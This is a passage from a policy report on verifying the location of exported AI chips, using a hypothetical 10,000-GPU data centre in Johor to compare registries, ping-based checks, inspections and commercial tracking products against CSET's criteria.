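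A change of customers can also create a licence problem. The November rule caps computing power for companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent at the equivalent of roughly 760 H100s. The Johor site could exceed that cap by renting less than a tenth of its GPUs to such companies.

Scrapped GPUs need a physical check. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes verified decommissioning, similar to the disposal of chemical or nuclear materials, so that owners can't declare chips obsolete and quietly resell them. In Johor, an auditor could count the 8,400 GPUs from the scrapped servers, match them to the registry and watch a recycler destroy them. Nvidia would then revoke their certificates. Revocation alone wouldn't stop the GPUs from running AI models in China.

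At the end of the five years, the accounts should balance. The registry would list the original 10,000 GPUs and 225 replacements, for a total of 10,225. The server maker would have received 225 failed GPUs, the new owner would have 1,600, and the recycler would have destroyed 8,400. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares such a registry to the accounts that nuclear operators keep of their material. If the total is 40 short, someone has to find the missing GPUs, even if no individual check failed.

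### Three points of entry

Tracking for the Johor servers could come from software on existing chips, a module or enclosure added by the server maker, or features built into future chips.

| | Software on existing chips | Added module or enclosure | Features in future chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | About 60 days to a year | One to two years to develop, then about a year to produce and fit | Probably several years |
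| Who must agree | Chipmaker, landmark operator and server owner | Module maker, server maker and server owner, plus the chipmaker if the GPUs must sign | Chip designer, its manufacturers and future buyers |
| Does it reach servers already abroad? | Yes, if the chip supports it and the owner installs it | Only if the owner lets technicians in | No |

The shortest estimate for software is 60 days, from a rule Burga drafted under which location checks could begin to count towards looser export limits that long after publication. The draft would have amended the January 2025 licensing rules, most of which BIS formally rescinded in November 2026, so the 60 days is Burga's opinion of what is feasible, not a deadline. IAPS's estimate of about a year seems safer. Nvidia demonstrated its own tool privately by December 2025 and released it to all its data-centre customers about five months later,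 but it still hasn't published how accurate the location check is. New landmarks would also need testing in Malaysia.

The estimate for added hardware is from Scher and Thiergart. An exporter might do better with a control board already on sale, such as Axiado's, which would need only new firmware. Fitting boards to servers already in Johor would take more work. At an hour per server, four technicians would need about eight weeks, and the cloud company would lose 10,000 GPU-hours. Nvidia's NVL72 racks would need a different version, because their control module is about 10 percent smaller than the standard one.

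A control module also sits outside the main path for data entering and leaving the GPUs. *Technical Options* warns that this may make its readings easier to fake. The module can identify the server, but it is poorly placed to monitor what the GPUs are doing.

Features in future chips could avoid some of these weaknesses. Burga's draft would have let exporters count features that sharply slow a misused chip after ten months, but it acknowledged that some security features would need years of research. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests an intermediate step, in which a custom network card monitors a whole server and relies on the confidential computing features in current chips. Engineers could use these early systems to find major flaws before building the design into a chip.

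For a sale in early 2027, the practical choice is to start with software and a seal. The exporter could add a module with location firmware when one is available, and the cloud company would get any new chip features when it next bought servers.

### Who should hold the data

IAPS proposes that BIS keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS or accredited auditors would carry out inspections and upload the results to a BIS database, and chipmakers would run the landmarks. In Johor, Nvidia would then be responsible for checking whether its own customer had broken the rules. An auditor should therefore receive the timings directly from the landmarks, signed and unedited, so that Nvidia could not leave out an unfavourable result.

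The server maker needs the list that links GPUs to servers, because it handles repairs. BIS needs to know about changes of owner and location and about unexplained flags, but it doesn't need every hourly ping. The cloud company should be able to see everything the others hold about it, so it can correct a wrong serial number before the mistake leads to an investigation. None of them needs to know what the GPUs are computing in order to check the GPUs' location.

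The registry would be sensitive even without such details, because it would show thieves and competitors where $350 million of equipment is. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) raised privacy as an issue and suggested tracking only certain chips or volumes, where individuals have less at stake. That would suit export control, since few individuals own racks of B200s.

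### What a registry adds

A landmark can show that a GPU is in or near Johor, but the exporter needs a registry to tell whether it should be there and how many others have failed to report. With a list of the 10,000 GPUs that should respond, the exporter can notice if a single one is missing. If the same serial number appears in two countries, someone has probably copied a sticker. A registry also means that a smuggler has to make a GPU appear to be at its registered site, rather than anywhere outside China. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) adds that if a registry covered a large share of existing chips, it would be hard to evade by splitting an AI training run across many sites, because that takes more hardware in total than one large cluster.

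Setting up a registry is not technically difficult, and Scher and Thiergart think it would take less than a year. Keeping it accurate is harder, because each sale has to update it, and BIS can't easily compel a reseller in another country to report one. IAPS would like the registry to cover re-exports but doubts that every foreign government would cooperate. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that such a system could become symbolic without regular, credible verification. For the Johor registry, someone would have to visit the building to check the claims recorded there.

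New chips are the easiest to register, because they come from few factories. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips at the necessary level in 2023. A smuggler couldn't secretly build another plant, so almost every new AI chip could enter the registry before its first sale.

Older chips are harder to track. Nvidia and the server makers have sales records for them, but many have since changed hands, and an owner who bought smuggled GPUs has no reason to register them. For some years, an unregistered GPU found in Shenzhen could have come from almost anywhere. If the GPU came from the Johor sale, investigators could trace it to a particular server, that server's last reply and the company responsible for it.

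## How the products compare on accuracy, security and cost

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET published the main independent comparison of ways to locate exported AI chips. They rated types of methods rather than companies' products, but their criteria also help in judging the products.

### Four criteria and five kinds of method

CSET judged each method on whether it is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In the ordinary sense of those words, a method is verifiable if an outsider can check the result without trusting the owner, accurate if it locates the chip closely enough to be useful, secure if it still works when the owner tries to cheat, and repeatable if it can be run repeatedly over the chip's life.

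The researchers reviewed physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation based on satellites, ping times or the layout of the networks a chip connects to. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. The others all fell short on security, and some also on verifiability or accuracy.

Security is hard to achieve because the owner controls the building, the network and usually the server's software. An owner can feed false signals to a satellite receiver, route a chip's traffic through another country, or alter inventory software to report invented readings. None of these requires the key inside the chip, so a timed reply signed with that key is harder to fake. An inspector can also examine the hardware directly.

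IAPS took a different view of mail-in checks, which it calls random return requests. It rated their effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspections and ping-based checks, and rated video checks as medium. A high rating means that even a well-resourced, state-linked buyer would find the method hard to evade. The ratings are based on the researchers' judgement, not on empirical tests.

The disagreement depends partly on how the GPU is checked when the package arrives. A smuggler could move the serial number from a diverted GPU to another one, or send a replica. IAPS would train embassy staff to spot both tricks, and the staff could also have the GPU sign a fresh challenge. Neither step would show where the GPU had been the day before, so CSET's stricter verdict seems right for a location check.

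Video inspections have a similar weakness, since the owner's staff are in the room and the auditor isn't. IAPS suggests placing each fixed camera in view of another, so that the second records anyone who tampers with the first. It also describes a system from nuclear inspections that adds laser scanners to the cameras and detects movement around a guarded object, so a smuggler would have to fool both. The extra equipment would make cheating harder but reduce the savings from not sending an inspector.

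### What an inspector can miss

Inspectors need to know what should be in the building, but according to IAPS, licence applications and export filings show how many chips a customer has received in total, not how many it has now. Even without serial numbers, a visit can expose a large fraud. If a company has bought 10,000 GPUs for a building with room for 2,000, the inspector has good reason to ask where the other 8,000 are.

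Smaller diversions can escape a random sample. Suppose 50 of the 1,250 servers in the Johor example have gone to China. An inspector picks 50 servers at random from the sales records and asks to see each one. The chance that all 50 are still there is:

(1,200 / 1,250) × (1,199 / 1,249) × … × (1,151 / 1,201) ≈ 0.12

The inspector therefore has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one gap. If only five servers are missing, the chance falls to about 18 percent. The inspector would have to check about 560 servers, or 45 percent of the site, to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion that small.

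The inspector must choose which servers to check from the records rather than from the machines on the floor, because checking every twenty-fifth machine in an aisle may uncover a fake but won't reveal that a server is missing.

Repeat visits raise the chance of catching at least one missing server to about 56 percent over four visits, if the same five servers stay missing and each visit checks a new random sample. A smuggler could instead take the same number of GPUs, 40, by removing one from each of 40 servers. An inspector who opened 50 servers and checked every GPU would then have about an 81 percent chance of noticing, while one who read only the outside labels would have no chance.

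A ping-based system can check all 1,250 servers every day, so it has no sampling error. But it will miss any server whose keys a smuggler has copied, no matter how often it runs. Random inspections are useful against such a smuggler because he can't know in advance which servers the inspector will ask to see.

Both methods can also miss hardware at an undeclared site. IAPS compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The agency had relied heavily on inspecting particular facilities, and it later began using a broader range of information about each country's nuclear capabilities.

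### Diverted chips found per dollar

CSET researchers compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect in each. Feldgoise told Tavenner that physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in any scenario.

CSET also found that ping-based verification scales better as companies deploy more chips, and a rough calculation shows why. IAPS puts the yearly cost of a landmark network at up to $12.5 million. If an inspection cost $20,000, an assumption made only for illustration, the same money would pay for 625 visits. At 50 servers per visit, inspectors could check 31,250 servers a year for $400 each. The landmarks could check 12,500 servers a day, which is about 4.6 million checks a year at less than $3 each. Adding another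 data centre would require more inspection visits but might not require another landmark.

An inspector's check is worth more than a single ping, so the two unit costs aren't directly comparable. The cost per ping also excludes the cost of investigating failed pings, and a data centre that loses its internet connection could produce 1,250 of them in an hour.

The simulation is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one favourable set of inputs. But its 10 million scenarios are calculations, not observations of real smuggling. No one has published how many diverted chips a working ping-based system has caught or has missed because an owner cheated. A method that finds more chips per dollar than another can still miss most smuggled chips.

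CSET concludes that location verification would help enforcement at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It also says that the methods have significant shortcomings, which limit their value and have received too little attention. Smugglers would have to spend money to evade the checks, which might deter some of them, but Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know exactly how many.

The broad aim of enforcement is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings, and Feldgoise does not expect enforcement to stop all smuggling. By that standard, a method that would probably detect the loss of 50 servers from Johor could be worth having even if it often missed the loss of five.

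### How accurate a location needs to be

Voltgrid News reported that CSET puts the accuracy of ping-based verification at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That is better than the 50 miles (80 km) quoted by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and close to Alpay and Alpay's best result of 44 km. Their other result was 270 km, so an exporter shouldn't plan around the best case.

An error of 32 km is small enough for many country checks. Hanoi is more than 100 km from the Chinese border, so an estimate with that error would show that a server there was outside China, but one with an error of 270 km would not. Even the best result can't reliably distinguish between nearby data centres. If a licence allows servers in one building in Johor, the owner could move them to another building across town, or across the strait to Singapore, without clearly changing the estimate.

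Such precision also requires signing time to vary little, since a difference of a third of a millisecond would add about another 32 km. An inspector can identify the exact rack, but can confirm the location only for the day of the visit.

### The products side by side

The table and the judgements after it apply CSET's criteria to the published evidence on each commercial product. CSET did not rate the products itself. On-site inspection is included for comparison.

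| Product or method | What it can show | What it relies on | Works on chips already sold? | How far tested | On sale? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Which hardware is in the building that day | Alert inspectors and accurate records | Yes | In regular use, but smugglers have allegedly staged visits | BIS and Nvidia already carry out checks |
| GeoComply | The device is within a certain distance of a landmark | A key in the device and honest landmarks | Yes, with suitable firmware | Others have demonstrated the method on an H100; no error rate for GeoComply's service | Offered by demonstration |
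| Lucid's module | An enrolled server is running, and roughly how much it computes | The module's key and a first visit by an auditor | Yes, if the owner admits technicians | Attack test planned on two servers | No, prototype |
| Caspia's neighbour check | Servers are still close together | A key in each server | Not stated | No published test | No |
| Rambus's start-up check | The chip's rough region when it starts | A security processor and protected clock in the chip | No, unless the chip already has them | Proposal | Security circuits only |
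| Axiado's boards and ZeroRISC's chip | The device's identity and unaltered firmware | A key in the board or chip | Axiado's boards, in servers with a suitable slot | No location test | Yes, without location checks |
| TamperSec's enclosure | Nobody has opened the protected hardware | Sensors and an honest manufacturer | Only by retrofit | No published independent test | No, in development |
| GPU fingerprinting | The GPU matches an earlier record | Records made while the exporter has the GPU | Only if someone records the GPU first | 24 rented GPUs | No, research |
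| Nvidia Fleet Intelligence | The GPU's identity, firmware and estimated location | Nvidia's keys and servers, and the customer's software | Yes, but attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin | Over 100,000 GPUs monitored; no published location error | Yes, free |

GeoComply proposes a method that passed CSET's review, but its service can meet the security criterion only with keys that another company controls.

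Fleet Intelligence is harder to classify because it resembles both an inventory management tool and a ping-based system. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool uses server telemetry and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. The telemetry has the same weakness that ruled out inventory tools. Nvidia has not said which messages the tool times or how accurate the results are, so repeatability is the only criterion it clearly meets.

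Lucid's module can also send evidence continuously, but an auditor has to supply the location. If the module performs well and Lucid publishes the failures as promised, its planned red-team test should provide better evidence on security than any other vendor has published for tracking.

Caspia's check can't establish which country a server is in, because the server and all its neighbours can be moved together. Rambus's silicon security director told Semiconductor Engineering that the company's proposal gives only a coarse location. The chip also checks its location only when it starts, so months may pass between checks if a data centre leaves the server running.

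Axiado, ZeroRISC and TamperSec don't offer a location check, so the accuracy criterion doesn't apply to them. They could make someone else's check more secure by supplying a protected key or destroying the key if someone opens the hardware. The fingerprint from Tee and Happel is still too slow for a timed check.

No product yet meets all four criteria by itself, based on the published evidence. The most promising near-term combination for exports is a key in each Nvidia GPU, landmarks run by another company, and inspections when a check fails. A tamper-resistant enclosure could replace a simple seal once one is ready.

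A buyer can't compare these options properly on price because GeoComply and Lucid publish no prices for tracking. The purchase price might also be small compared with the cost of downtime, repairs and following up failed checks.

CSET recommends a testing period in which companies could choose their own method. Feldgoise told Tavenner that any method should qualify if it meets all four criteria. BIS could later require the method that worked best or keep letting companies choose. The testing period would give vendors a reason to publish error rates and to let outsiders attack their products.

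### Who must be trusted

An on-site inspection depends on the inspectors being honest and able to spot deception by the people they meet. A ping-based system shifts much of that trust to whoever runs the landmarks and receives the results. CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run both the landmark servers and the servers that handle reports, to avoid conflicts of interest.

GeoComply would fit that role better than Nvidia because it doesn't sell chips. But GeoComply lets the exporter set the risk thresholds, so an exporter that wanted to avoid trouble could set them so loosely that few servers ever failed the check. Certification would therefore have to cover the thresholds as well as the company running the servers.

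Nvidia's board created a committee for national security and export controls on 17 November 2026, and on 30 November the company said it would hire a chief compliance officer who would report to the chief executive and the board, according to Voltgrid News. These changes may make Nvidia quicker to act on a warning from Fleet Intelligence, but they do not make it an independent third party.

The other products each require trust in a different party. A neighbour check relies on whoever collects the logs and confirms where the group began. Lucid's module relies on the auditor who first links it to a building, and a sealed enclosure relies on its manufacturer.

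### Lead or proof

A failed location check is rarely enough for a penalty. In Tavenner's interview, Feldgoise describes location verification as a source of leads for investigators. AI Frontiers likewise presents the checks as a way to direct BIS's limited resources towards suspicious activity.

Suppose smugglers have taken five of the 1,250 Johor servers, and on an average day 1 percent of the rest are off for maintenance. About 17 servers then fail to reply, 12 because of maintenance and five because they were stolen, so a flag raised that day has less than a one-in-three chance of pointing to a diverted server. If nearly all the servers under maintenance are back within a week, perhaps six still fail to reply, including the five stolen ones. Flags raised after a week are therefore much more reliable, but one of the six would still be false, and at a site with no diversion every flag would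 be false.

A fast reply to a landmark in China would place a server there. For example, if a GPU sold to Johor signed a reply to a landmark in Shenzhen within 2 ms, it would have to be within 300 km of Shenzhen. A smuggler would have good reason to stop the GPU from answering, so investigators will usually have only slow replies or no reply, neither of which shows that the server is in China.

Tamper alarms and fingerprint mismatches can also have innocent causes, and a server that an inspector can't find may be in a repair shop. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case are much stronger evidence, because an honest owner has no obvious reason to put a real server's serial number on a machine that doesn't work.
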